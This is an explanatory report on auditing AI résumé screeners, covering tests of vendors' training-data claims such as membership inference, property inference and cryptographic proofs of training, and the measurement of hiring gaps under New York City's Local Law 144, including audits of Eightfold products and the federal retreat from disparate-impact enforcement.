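A vendor may make claims about its training data but refuse to show the data to an auditor. For example, the vendor of the résumé screener might state that half of its training records came from women and that it used no data from a certain job board. The auditor can look for traces of the data in the model's behaviour, which takes less cooperation from the vendor but seldom shows conclusively whether such claims are true. It can also ask for a cryptographic proof, which can establish more but requires the vendor's help and has so far worked mostly for small models.

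### Searching for a single record

Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues developed it as a privacy attack in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016), and it needs only black-box access. It works because models tend to fit the examples they learned from better than new ones. If the screener predicts a 99% chance of being hired for one past applicant and about 70% for very similar applicants, it may have memorised that applicant's record.

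The simplest score for testing whether a record was in the training data is the model's loss. Loss measures how far a prediction is from the recorded answer or, for a language model, how improbable the text is under the model. The test labels every record with a loss below some threshold as a member of the training data. Its false positive rate is the share of records outside the training data that it labels as members. This rate has to be low, because with each false positive the auditor falsely accuses the vendor of training on that record.

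Some records are easy to predict even if the model has never seen them, so better scores adjust for difficulty. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) compared five scores. One was the model's loss on the text alone. The others subtracted a second model's loss on the same text, divided the loss by the text's compressed size, compared the loss with that on slightly altered copies, or averaged the log-probabilities of only the least probable words.

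Duan and colleagues tried these scores on the Pythia language models, which have up to 12 billion parameters and public training data. Except on computer code, no score had an AUROC above 0.6, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Developers usually train a model on a huge body of text only about once, so one document leaves little trace. Documents outside the training data also resemble those inside it. In the Wikipedia articles that the developers had held out, an average of 32.5% of seven-word sequences also appeared in the training data. Duan and colleagues attribute the better results of earlier studies to comparison documents that were newer than the training data. A test could succeed in those studies by detecting signs of a text's date rather than whether the model was trained on it.

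Stronger tests do somewhat better. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 language models with up to a billion parameters. For each target model, they trained 128 others on random halves of the same pool of text to compare how models treat a document with and without training on it. The AUROC still stayed below 0.7 for models trained in the usual way. Of the 1,000 documents with the highest scores in one test, 287 were not in the training data.

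Training on the same records repeatedly makes them easier to detect. When Hayes and colleagues trained a model on the same data for ten passes instead of one, the AUROC rose from 0.573 to 0.797. The training records of a small screener that a vendor trained with many passes over 10,000 records may therefore be easier to detect than those of a large language model.

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) report the most tightly controlled test so far. They repeated a stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, a language model whose developer has released its data and training recipe. They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents, inserted one at random from each pair, and compared the resulting model with the released one, which had learned from almost identical data without the insertions. For documents inserted once and verified as new to the model,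 the comparison had an AUROC of 0.767. But at a false positive rate of 1%, it detected only 3.8% of the inserted documents. The best score that didn't use a second model had an AUROC of 0.566.

A test this weak is of little use for finding a few documents among many. If an auditor screened 100,000 documents and the developer had trained on 200 of them, the test would correctly flag about 8 and wrongly flag about 998.

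### Testing a whole collection

A tester can combine the small traces that individual documents leave in a model. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership inference works on language models only when the tester has several documents from the same source. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, the test needed 13 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting that the developer had used the collection, with a 5% risk of a false positive. It needed 87 pairs when the comparison was an earlier public version of the model.

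For the job board, this means finding résumés that closely match its own but that the vendor certainly did not use. Banaei and colleagues found that scientific papers they had never inserted also became more probable under the model, because it had learned from similar papers. This shift was almost twice as large as the extra effect of inserting a paper. An auditor who compared the job board's engineering résumés with another site's nursing résumés could therefore mistake the effect of training on other engineering résumés for proof that the vendor had copied the job board's.

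### Why a positive result is hard to defend

To present a positive result as proof, the auditor has to know the false positive rate, which requires knowing how the model would have treated the record if the developer had left it out. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that outsiders cannot find this out for a large commercial model, because they don't know what else it learned from and training it again would cost too much. Better scores don't remove this difficulty, including the one in *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026), which improved the detection rate by over 25% at low false positive rates.

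The usual substitutes for retraining a model without the disputed text do not give a reliable false positive rate. Some researchers estimate the rate from articles published after the developer stopped collecting data, but these cover different events. Others compare a published text with unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with this second method through a thought experiment in which J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could have called him Leo Osborne. A model that had never been trained on the books would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne" in their text, because the web is full of reviews and fan pages about Harry Potter.

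The argument is weaker for a small résumé screener, because the vendor could retrain it in an afternoon without the disputed records. But an auditor with enough access to supervise the retraining could usually search the training file instead.

Near-copies can also cause false positives. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, fine-tuned a language model on news articles, many of which exist in several slightly different versions. They set their membership test to a false positive rate of 1% for articles with no version in the training data. When the model had been trained on another version of an article, the test wrongly labelled 99.7% of the absent articles as training data. Removing the closest copies and retraining did not solve the problem.

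People send nearly the same résumé to many employers and websites, so a positive result on the auditor's test might show only that the vendor had some version of the résumé, perhaps from a client entitled to share it. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, describe how a company could use this weakness in court by running the auditor's test on similar records it had not trained on and showing the judge how many the test flagged.

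Data owners can get much better evidence if they mark their data before a vendor collects it. Suppose the job board draws one code at random from 1,000 possible codes and hides it in its pages. If the vendor never used those pages, the chance that its model would rank the hidden code among the 10 most probable is at most 10 in 1,000, or 1%. The calculation needs no retraining, but it assumes that nobody else copied the code. Zhang and colleagues also accept two other kinds of evidence: watermarks, which are statistical patterns that the owner adds to a text, and word-for-word reproduction of long passages by the model. A screener that outputs only a score can't reproduce passages, and it may give an auditor no way to rank codes either.

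None of these methods can confirm the vendor's claim that it did not use the job board's data. A negative result does not prove that an example was absent from training (*Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models*, 2026), and a test that detects 3.8% of the documents used will miss the other 96.2%.

### Estimating the share of women

The claim that half of the records came from women concerns the whole dataset, so the auditor needs a different method. Property inference, also called distribution inference, estimates such a share from the trained model. The auditor collects its own applications and assembles many training sets from them, some with 10% women, some with 20% and so on. It trains a "shadow model" on each set. The auditor then trains another model to predict the share of women from a shadow model's parameters or outputs, and applies it to the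 vendor's model.

Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, tested this with access to the models' parameters, using up to 800 shadow models for each mixture. They report mean squared errors, whose square roots give a typical error in percentage points:

| What the model predicted | Share estimated | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Income, from census records | White people | 30 points |
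| Income, from census records | Women | 23 points |
| Gender, from photographs of celebrities | Older people | 22 points |
| Smiling, from photographs of celebrities | Women | 17 points |
| Age, from X-rays of hands | Women | 3 points |

In the census tests, always guessing 50% would have given a typical error of about 32 points, so the estimates of the share of white people were hardly better than that guess. The estimates also tended towards the middle, and most of those for women fell between 20% and 60% whatever the true share. An estimate near 50% is therefore weak evidence for a vendor's claim of 50%. If the résumé screener behaved like the census models, an estimate of 30% would not refute that claim either, but it would if the typical error were 3 points.

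Poorly designed tests can look far more accurate than they are. An earlier study reported 97% accuracy in distinguishing models trained on data with 38% women from models trained on data with 65% women. Suri and Evans reproduced that result, then repeated the test with no overlap between the tester's and the developer's records, and with datasets that had the same size and proportion of high earners. Accuracy fell to 62%, compared with 50% for guessing.

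Suri, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Dissecting Distribution Inference*, found a better test that needs only black-box access. It compares the target's predictions with those of two sets of shadow models and picks the set whose predictions are closer. For an income model, it distinguished training data that was 50% women from training data that was 20% women about 90% of the time. But the auditor has to guess roughly what type of model the vendor used. When the shadow models were linear and the target was a small neural network, average accuracy across a range of mixtures was about 57%, compared with 82.5% when the types matched.

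A vendor can also defeat the test by resampling its data, which Suri and colleagues found highly effective as a privacy defence. If the vendor drew on its 1,200 women's records as often in total as on its 8,800 men's records, an auditor might infer that half the applicants were women, even though the model had still learned from only 1,200 women.

Language models allow a more direct approach, because they can generate examples that resemble their training data. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on conversations between patients and doctors, with women making up 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients. They then gave each model an opening, such as a patient greeting a doctor, generated thousands of continuations, and counted how many of the patients were women. When the models had learned to predict the whole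 conversation, the estimated share of women was off by an average of only 0.6 to 5.6 percentage points.

When the models had learned to predict only the doctors' answers, the errors reached 47 points. The imagined patients then seemed to reflect the original models, which produced 63–68% women before any fine-tuning. Shadow models reduced the errors to between 7 and 22 points. But when the auditor built them on a different original model from the vendor's, the error rose from 7 points to 20 for two of the three mixtures. A screener that learns to produce a score for a given résumé resembles the models that learned only the doctors' answers. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026) reports that alignment training, which developers use to shape how a model responds, also protects against such tests.

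### Proving which data produced the model

If the vendor cooperates, the auditor can use evidence from the training process. The vendor first gives the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the training file, which lets the vendor keep the file secret but not alter it unnoticed. The vendor must then show that this file has the claimed properties and that the model was trained on it.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) uses the term "proof-of-training-data" for any procedure that convinces a verifier which data produced a model. In one such procedure, the vendor saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's parameters, at regular intervals during training and records which data it used between checkpoints. A verifier can load one checkpoint, repeat the training on the recorded data and check whether the result is close to the next checkpoint.

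*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) considers repeating the training between saved checkpoints to check that a developer used no undisclosed data, and notes that repeating every interval amounts to repeating the whole training. Repeating only a sample takes less computation but can miss a lot. If a vendor saved checkpoints for 200 intervals and used undisclosed data in 5 of them, a verifier that repeated 20 at random would have a 41% chance of finding at least one. Repeating 100 would raise the chance to 97%. The verifier also needs the checkpoints and the data, which a secretive vendor may let it use only on the vendor's own computers.

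Choi and colleagues add two safeguards. The developer commits in advance to a random seed, the number from which the software derives its random choices, so it can't pick a convenient one afterwards. The verifier also checks whether each checkpoint fits the most recent data unusually well, as a model briefly does after training on them. Checkpoints help because a document's effect on the model can fade during training. Banaei and colleagues found that documents inserted early in the training stage kept at most 21% of their initial effect by the end. In the experiments by Choi and colleagues, their procedures caught many kinds of cheating.

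A vendor may need to prove only the share of women in its training data. *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (2023) calls this distributional property attestation. The vendor must convince a customer or regulator that the proportion of records with some attribute meets a value they both know. The customer can check this statistically using its own data, but that check is prone to the same errors as property inference. A cryptographic count of the women in the committed file avoids those errors.

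### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For training, the statement might be that a public training algorithm, applied to the committed data, produces the committed model. The vendor's computer translates every step of the calculation into equations and produces a proof that they all hold, which the verifier can check without seeing the résumés or the model's parameters.

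Producing such a proof takes far more computation than the training itself. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that most early systems handled only simple models, such as logistic regression and decision trees, and that some check only a random sample of the training steps. One system in a comparison in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proved the training of a logistic regression with about 1,000 parameters. Preparing the commitment took just over an hour, producing the proof took 10 minutes and checking it took 30 seconds. The proof was 350 megabytes.

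Neural networks need more elaborate methods. In *zkDL*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023) described their system as the first they knew of that could scale to networks with about a million parameters. *zkLLMPoT* handles models about a hundred times larger than any earlier system in its comparison, and the resources it needs do not grow with the number of training steps. It achieves this by proving a single run of the model instead of the steps that produced the model, so it certifies the outcome of training. This seems to leave more room for undisclosed data than proving every step would.

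A vendor whose screener is a logistic regression could therefore already consider a full proof of training. If the vendor built the screener on a general-purpose model, a proof of its fine-tuning would cover only the vendor's own records, and the original developer would have to prove the rest of the training.

Secure hardware is a cheaper alternative. The vendor trains the model in a protected area of a processor, which isolates the data and the program from the rest of the computer. The processor then signs a statement containing the fingerprints of the program, the training file and the finished model. The auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer and read the program to check that it does what the vendor claims. Researchers have repeatedly broken the protection on such processors, so the auditor can rely on a signed statement only if the particular chip is secure.

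### When the proof is valid but the claim is misleading

A proof about a training file doesn't show that the records in it are real. Suppose the vendor has 8,800 records from men and 1,200 from women, and invents records for another 7,600 women before making its commitment. It can then prove that exactly half of its 17,600 records are from women and that the model was trained on those records. To catch this, someone has to trace records back to real applications. If the auditor picks 20 records at random after the vendor has committed, it will almost certainly find several invented ones, and the vendor has to reveal only those 20.

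The demographic fields can be wrong even if every applicant is real. If the vendor guessed gender from first names, a flawless proof would confirm only the gender shares calculated from those guesses.

Even if a proof correctly shows that half of the records come from women, the data may still underrepresent them, because women might make up 80% of the people applying for the job. The auditor has to choose the reference population and the combinations of groups before the vendor computes the proof. The proof also doesn't cover records that the vendor deleted before committing to the file, and it doesn't show that "was hired" is a fair label. Finally, the auditor has to check that the model in the proof is the one the employer uses.

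The table sets out how far each test can support or refute a claim.

| Vendor's claim | Test | Access needed | Strength of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We did not use this record" | Membership inference | Scores or word probabilities, preferably with a similar model for comparison | Weak either way, since near-copies cause false positives and most records leave little trace |
| "We did not use this collection" | Membership inference on many records | The same, plus closely matched records that the vendor did not use | Moderate evidence against the claim if positive, but little support for it if negative |
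| "We did not use this website" | Ranking of a random code planted in advance | Word probabilities | Strong evidence against the claim if positive, but little support for it if negative |
| "Half of our records came from women" | Property inference with shadow models | Outputs or parameters, similar data and knowledge of the model type | Usually weak, though it can expose a large misstatement |
| "Half of our records came from women" | Cryptographic count of the committed file | The commitment and the proof | Strong for what the file contains, but no evidence that the records are true |
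| "This file alone produced the model" | Repeating the training steps | Checkpoints, data, code and the random seed | Strong if the auditor repeats every step, otherwise dependent on the sample |
| "This file alone produced the model" | Zero-knowledge proof of every training step | The commitments and the proof | Very strong, but practical only for fairly small models |
| "This file alone produced the model" | Secure hardware | The signed statement and the training program | Strong if the chip is secure and the program is sound |

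## Measuring gaps in outcomes between groups

An auditor can measure how groups of applicants fare once an employer uses a model, even without knowing which data the vendor used. New York City's Local Law 144 prescribes the best-known calculation. The arithmetic is simple, but the result depends heavily on which applicants the auditor counts and where the auditor sets the cut-off.

### The calculation that New York City requires

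Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the auditor calculates impact ratios from selection rates if a tool selects people or sorts them into classes. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses scoring rates, counting everyone who scored above the median of all applicants.

The auditor calculates impact ratios three times: for men and women, for seven racial and ethnic categories, and for the 14 combinations of the two. In the city's worked example, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48.0%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47.0%), so the women's impact ratio is 0.979. Another 250 people had no recorded sex or race. The auditor leaves them out of the calculation but must report how many there were.

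The audit must normally use historical data, meaning records of the tool's real use. Several employers can pool their records, and an employer may rely on the pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Test data, including any data made for the audit, is allowed only when there are too few historical records for a "statistically significant" audit. The city has not defined that phrase, so the auditor decides what it means. If the auditor uses test data, the published summary must explain why and say where the data came from.

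The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection does not let auditors use inferred data on sex or race, even when an employer never asked applicants for this information. The ban prevents the kind of error that raised the invented screener's ratio from 0.64 to 0.81, but it also excludes everyone who skipped the question from the audit.

An auditor may leave a group that makes up less than 2% of the data out of the impact ratios, but must justify the omission and still publish the group's size and its selection or scoring rate. Idiro Analytics' *Phenom Fit Score Gen 1 AEDT Audit Report* (2026) omits Native American and Native Hawaiian applicants under this rule and gives neither figure. The audit covered 12.5 million applications, so a group could have had almost 250,000 applications and still fallen below 2%. The usual justification, that small groups give unreliable results, makes little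 sense at that scale.

### Two audits of Eightfold's software

Eightfold AI sells hiring software to large employers. In 2026, BABL AI audited two Eightfold products. These were criterion audits, so Eightfold ran the tests itself. One product, the Matching Model, rates how well a candidate fits a job, from 0 to 5 stars in half-star steps. The other, the AI Interviewer, questions candidates aloud, and a language model then scores the transcript.

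| | Matching Model | AI Interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Records with known gender | 23.8 million | 1,645 |
| Records with unknown gender | 75.0 million | 1,235 |
| Lower gender ratio | 0.962 (men) | 0.990 (women) |
| Records used for race | 15.5 million real assessments | 1,666 invented interviews |
| Lowest ratio by race | 0.938 (Asian) | 0.963 (Native American) |
| Lowest ratio for a combined group | 0.880 (Asian women) | 0.939 (Native American men and Native Hawaiian women) |

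Both products passed. In BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2026), which covers the AI Interviewer, a pass means that Eightfold's testing met BABL AI's criteria. Under these criteria, a product can still pass if a group's ratio is below 0.80, but the company has to offer a justification.

The Matching Model results show why the law requires results for combinations of sex and race. Neither sex has a ratio below 0.962 and no race has one below 0.938, but Asian women have a ratio of 0.880 compared with Hispanic women, the highest-scoring group. Eightfold AI's *Our bias audit results, published in full* (2026) states that women scored higher than men in every racial group, but its table shows that 64.1% of Asian men and 62.1% of Asian women reached the median.

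For the AI Interviewer, Eightfold had too little data on applicants' race, so it used test data. It had a language model play job candidates with 12 personas, such as "competent", "anxious" and "evasive", and gave them names that a language model had generated for each racial group. Only the names indicated race. BABL AI drew special attention to the test data in its opinion letter and warned that real interviews might turn out differently. The test could not detect problems such as those caused by speech recognition that makes more mistakes with some accents.

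### What missing applicants can hide

The Matching Model audit excluded an unusually high share of records, 76% from the gender comparison and 85% from the race comparison. *Towards Using AI Bias Audits As Inputs For Red Teaming and Performance* (Ogbanufe, 2026) found that the share of records missing demographic data in audits under the law ranged from under 3% to over 50%.

A large sample does not solve this problem. The 23.8 million records with a stated gender are far more than enough if people who decline to give their gender resemble those who give it, but if the two groups differ, more records from people who gave it would not help. Suppose half of the 75 million records missing a gender belonged to women and half to men, and 60% of those men but only 44% of those women reached the median. The women's ratio for all the records would then be 0.80 instead of the 1.00 in the audit. The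 published figures give no reason to expect such a gap, but they can't rule it out.

The AI Interviewer audit allows a more exact calculation because it also reports results by age for every applicant. (Eightfold inferred the ages, which the city's ban does not prevent because the law does not require results by age.) The scoring rate was 80.2% for the 121 applicants over 40 and 72.3% for the other 2,759, so about 2,092 of the 2,880 applicants reached the cut-off. About 1,238 of them were among the 1,645 applicants with a known gender. The remaining 854 or so were among the 1,235 applicants with no recorded gender, so about 69% of that group reached the cut-off and about 381 applicants did not.

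Suppose that half of the 1,235 were women and that all 381 low scorers were among them. The scoring rate would then be about 52% for all women and 84% for all men, a ratio of about 0.63 instead of 0.990. If all the low scorers were men, the men's ratio would be about 0.70. Both cases are extreme and assume that Eightfold used the same cut-off for the age and gender tables.

A less extreme assumption gives a better idea of how robust the result is. With the same even split, the women's ratio would fall to 0.80 if about 55% of the women and 84% of the men whose gender was not recorded reached the cut-off. That would be a gap of 29 percentage points, compared with less than one point among people whose gender was recorded. Such a large gap seems unlikely, so the audit provides reasonable evidence that the women's ratio is not below 0.80, but it does not justify reporting the ratio to three decimal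 places.

Auditors could publish such bounds with every ratio with little extra work. They could also follow up with a random sample of the people who left the question blank. They would learn more about them from even 200 answers than from another million records of people who had answered.

### Why the median can miss a gap

Employers rarely interview half of their applicants, but the scoring rate compares groups at exactly that point. Suppose two groups of equal size have normally distributed scores with the same spread, and their averages differ by 0.2 standard deviations. The impact ratio then depends on how selective the employer is:

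| Applicants who pass | Higher-scoring group | Lower-scoring group | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91.7% | 88.3% | 0.96 |
| 50% (the median) | 54.0% | 46.0% | 0.85 |
| 25% | 28.2% | 21.8% | 0.78 |
| 10% | 11.7% | 8.3% | 0.70 |
| 1% | 1.26% | 0.74% | 0.59 |

The tool would satisfy the four-fifths rule in a New York audit, yet an employer that interviewed the top 10% would get a ratio of 0.70. The gap in scores is the same in every row, but a small difference in averages has a larger proportional effect far from the middle of the distribution.

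Groups with the same average score can still pass a high cutoff at different rates. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which one group's scores are more widely spread. If both groups average 50 and the standard deviations are 8 and 12, half of each group scores above the median, a ratio of 1.00. But about 3% of the first group and 11% of the second score above 65, a ratio of 0.29.

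Filippi and colleagues, who worked at the audit company Holistic AI, also found this problem in real data. A recruitment company had used ten models to score 77,460 candidates from 0 to 100, with a pass mark of 50. For one model, candidates of two or more ethnicities had a ratio of 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the pass mark. They compared the two cut-offs for each model by gender and by ethnicity, making 20 comparisons. In three of these, a ratio was below 0.80 at the pass mark but not at the median. In another, the ratio for Asian candidates was just under 0.80 at the median but 0.91 at the pass mark.

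Filippi and colleagues propose two measures that use the whole range of scores. One is the average impact ratio over every possible cut-off, and the other is the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.80. These measures are useful if nobody knows how employers will use the scores. If the employer has a fixed cut-off, the auditor should use that cut-off, as they recommend.

### Tied scores and pooled jobs

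The city's definition counts people who score above the median, which seems to exclude those who score exactly the median, but both Eightfold audits included them. In the AI Interviewer audit, about 73% of applicants scored at or above the median. No more than half can score above a median, so if the audit used the same cut-off for everyone, more than a fifth of applicants must have scored exactly the median.

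How an audit counts scores that fall exactly on the median can decide whether a tool passes. Suppose two groups have 100 applicants each. In the first, 45 score above the median and 20 exactly on it. In the second, 30 score above it and 40 exactly on it. Counting everyone at or above the median gives rates of 65% and 70%, and a ratio of 0.93. Counting only those above it gives 45% and 30%, and a ratio of 0.67. The Matching Model has only 11 possible scores, so ties are bound to be common. An auditor of a tool like this should publish both versions, or the full distribution of scores in each group.

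Pooling different jobs can also hide a gap. The city allows it, and the Matching Model audit used one median for all its records, even though Eightfold AI's *Eightfold Matching Model* (2025) explains that the same candidate's score varies from job to job. In this invented example, the cut-off is the median for both jobs together:

| | Women above the cut-off | Men above the cut-off | Women's impact ratio |
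|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing | 440 of 800 (55%) | 150 of 200 (75%) | 0.73 |
| Engineering | 50 of 200 (25%) | 360 of 800 (45%) | 0.56 |
| Both jobs | 490 of 1,000 (49%) | 510 of 1,000 (51%) | 0.96 |

Women do much worse than men in each job. The combined result looks almost equal because most women applied for nursing, where scores were higher for both men and women. With different numbers, combining the jobs could also create a gap that exists in neither job.

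Idiro Analytics avoided this by calculating a separate median for each of Phenom's 260,985 job postings. The lowest ratio it found was 0.83, for white men. But it then added up the results for all postings, so a large gap at one employer could be hidden by thousands of employers without one. Workday's *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight* describes an approach that covers only the five job profiles with the most applications in the New York area. The results for those five jobs are easier to interpret. To measure gaps in its own hiring, an employer needs a separate calculation for each type of job with enough applicants.

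### When a difference could be chance

The city's first worked example contains one ratio below 0.80. The tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women, or 41.2%, which gives a ratio of 0.789. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Readers can't tell from a ratio alone how many people it is based on, so the auditor should publish a confidence interval with it.

Comparing every group with the highest one exaggerates differences that arise by chance. Suppose an unbiased tool scores 14 combined groups of 100 applicants each, and every applicant has a 50% chance of scoring above the median. By luck, the highest group will typically reach about 58% and the lowest about 42%, so the ratio of lowest to highest will be around 0.71. With 10,000 applicants in each group, it would be about 0.97. An auditor can reduce this effect by comparing each group with everyone else, though Local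 Law 144 still requires the ratio to the highest group.

In the Matching Model audit, the gap between men and women is 2.3 percentage points. That is more than 100 times its standard error of about 0.02 points, but few people would consider a gap of that size serious in a single decision.

These standard errors also assume that the records are independent. They often aren't, because one person may apply for many jobs and appear in the data each time. For example, about 4.2 million applications screened with pymetrics models came from about 3.4 million people. The auditor should group each person's applications when calculating the margin of error.

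### Error rates, calibration and selection rates can conflict

The impact ratio does not measure whether the tool selected the right people. A tool that picked applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1.00 in a large sample but would be useless. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino understand why the city chose the ratio, since it requires no information about who was suitable, but call it limited and misleading as the only measure of fairness.

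If the auditor has that information, it can compare error rates, as in the first example, where the false negative rates were 20% and 35%. It can also check whether scores are calibrated across groups, meaning that people with the same score are equally likely to be suitable, whichever group they belong to. For a tool that only selects or rejects, the closest equivalent is to compare the share of selected applicants in each group who are suitable.

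These measures usually can't all be equal at once. In the same example, half of group A's applicants are suitable, compared with 40% of group B's. The next table shows what happens in group B as the cut-off for that group changes:

| | Selection rate | Impact ratio | False positive rate | False negative rate | Suitable among those selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50% | 1.00 | 20% | 20% | 80% |
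| Group B, same share suitable | 35% | 0.70 | 12% | 30% | 80% |
| Group B, same error rates | 44% | 0.88 | 20% | 20% | 73% |
| Group B, same selection rate | 50% | 1.00 | 26% | 14% | 69% |

Each row for group B matches group A on one measure of fairness and differs on the others. The reason is a formula that Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, published in 2017:

false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × (1 − false negative rate)

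Here *p* is the share of the group that is suitable and *v* is the share of selected people who are suitable. If *p* differs between two groups but *v* and the false negative rate are the same for both, the false positive rates must differ, except in special cases such as a model that never selects an unsuitable person.

ProPublica found that a reoffending score had a higher false positive rate among Black defendants. The company behind the score replied that defendants labelled high risk were about equally likely to reoffend whatever their race. Both statements could be true because recorded reoffending rates differed by race, which explains much of the dispute.

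A better test can't remove this conflict, so the audit criteria have to specify which measure matters most, preferably before anyone sees the results. In hiring, there is a strong case for comparing false negative rates, because a false negative means an applicant loses an opportunity they deserved. The comparison still depends on a fair record of who was suitable. The choice of recorded outcome can change the result. The healthcare model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, for example, was calibrated for costs but badly miscalibrated for illness. In the United States, an employer also can't choose freely among the rows of the table, because Title VII bars different cut-offs by race or sex.

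### Swapping the names

A name-swap test looks for a different kind of unfairness by changing only the name on a résumé and comparing the scores. The qualifications stay the same, so they can't cause a difference in scores. Because each résumé is compared with itself, the test can detect much smaller effects than a comparison of different applicants can.

Even a small effect on scores can matter. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and one set of names lowers them by an average of 1 point, an employer that interviews the top 10% will have an impact ratio of about 0.84 between otherwise identical groups.

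Recent tests of language models have found bias in different directions. In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested three models that convert text into numbers and rank résumés by how closely they match a job description. The models significantly favoured names associated with white people in 85.1% of tests and women's names in 11.1%. In a 2025 study, Jiafu An and colleagues asked five chat models to score about 361,000 randomised résumés. The models scored women higher than men with similar qualifications but scored Black men lower. These differences could change the chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points. Also in 2025, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found that several leading models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men in realistic hiring scenarios, with interview rates differing by up to 12%.

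These findings are compatible because the researchers tested different systems and tasks. A model that measures the similarity between texts may reproduce associations from its training data fairly directly. Developers train chat models further to avoid offensive or discriminatory answers, and this training may reduce or reverse a bias. Karvonen and Marks found that gaps appeared when they added details to the instructions, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and a requirement to accept only the best candidates. A simple request to avoid bias, which had worked in plainer tests, no longer prevented the gaps. Names can also affect the result, since a name may suggest age or social class as well as race.

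An auditor has to test the version of the model that the employer uses, with the employer's real instructions and job descriptions, rather than rely on a published result for "language models" in general. It has to repeat the test when any of these change. It should also use many names for each group, so that one unusual name doesn't decide the result.

Eightfold's invented interviews were close to a name-swap test. If the 14 combined groups had each been an independent sample of 119 people, chance alone would typically have spread their scoring rates over about 15 percentage points. The actual spread was 4.2 points, which suggests that the interviews were near-copies of each other with different names. This is good evidence that names have little effect on the AI Interviewer's scores, but weak evidence about the impact ratio among real applicants, who also differ in their work histories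 and ways of speaking.

A tool can show no difference in a name-swap test and still have an impact ratio of 0.64, for example because it marks down career gaps. The test is also pointless if the vendor removes names before scoring. The auditor can then change other details that hint at a candidate's background, such as membership of a women's sports club or a degree from a historically Black university, although some of these might reasonably affect a score.

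### For and against the four-fifths rule

Local Law 144 requires the impact ratio but sets no minimum. Auditors have kept using the 0.80 threshold because readers expect one. It also has advantages. Anyone can calculate the ratio from two numbers, companies can't easily choose a more flattering measure, and the threshold doesn't flag trivial gaps just because a sample is large.

But a small gap in percentage points can fail the threshold while a much larger one passes. Selection rates of 4% and 3% give a ratio of 0.75, which fails, although the gap is one percentage point. Rates of 90% and 73% give 0.81, which passes, with a gap of 17 points. The result also depends on whether the auditor counts successes or failures. If 98% of one group and 90% of another pass a test, the ratio of pass rates is 0.92, well above the threshold, but people in the second group are five times as likely to fail.

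In a comment in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*, testing specialists make the more basic objection that a bias audit consisting only of impact ratios equates bias with any difference between groups. Professional standards for testing treat measurement bias as separate and more complex. A fair typing test can produce a low ratio if one group has had less practice, and a high ratio does not rule out an unfair test.

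The 0.80 threshold comes from the Uniform Guidelines, which allowed exceptions. Smaller gaps could count as adverse impact if they were both statistically and practically significant, and larger gaps might not count if they were based on small numbers. The threshold is still useful as a reason to look more closely, but it is a poor basis for conclusions such as Idiro Analytics' that Phenom's tool shows "consistent and equitable treatment across demographic groups".

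### The federal position on disparate impact

Under Title VII, a low impact ratio has never been enough by itself to make an employer liable. Hinckley Allen's *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape* describes a three-step test. The plaintiff first shows that a particular practice has a disparate impact. The employer can then show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. If the employer does so, the plaintiff can still win by identifying an equally effective practice with less disparate impact.

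The Trump administration has largely stopped enforcing this kind of liability. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to make enforcing it a low priority. According to the Justice Department's summary, its Office of Legal Counsel objected in a June 2026 opinion that the EEOC's guidelines made employers liable for unequal outcomes regardless of their likely intent, and so pressured them to discriminate by race. An employer worried about its impact ratio might, for example, favour applicants from one group to keep the ratio above 0.80.

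The opinion would make cases against employers much harder to win. According to L&E Global (2026), it would have courts presume that tests and background checks are related to the job, leaving employers liable only for "irrational or arbitrary practices with no plausible job-relatedness". Under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer whose selection procedure has an adverse impact must show through a formal study that the procedure is valid. A vendor of a résumé screener could probably meet the new standard without such a study.

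Other agencies have followed. Insurance Journal's *USDOT Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) reports that the Transportation Department announced it would no longer act on disparate impact. OPM, which manages federal personnel policy, removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC plans to rescind its parts of the Guidelines effective January 2027, which would not affect how other agencies interpret them.

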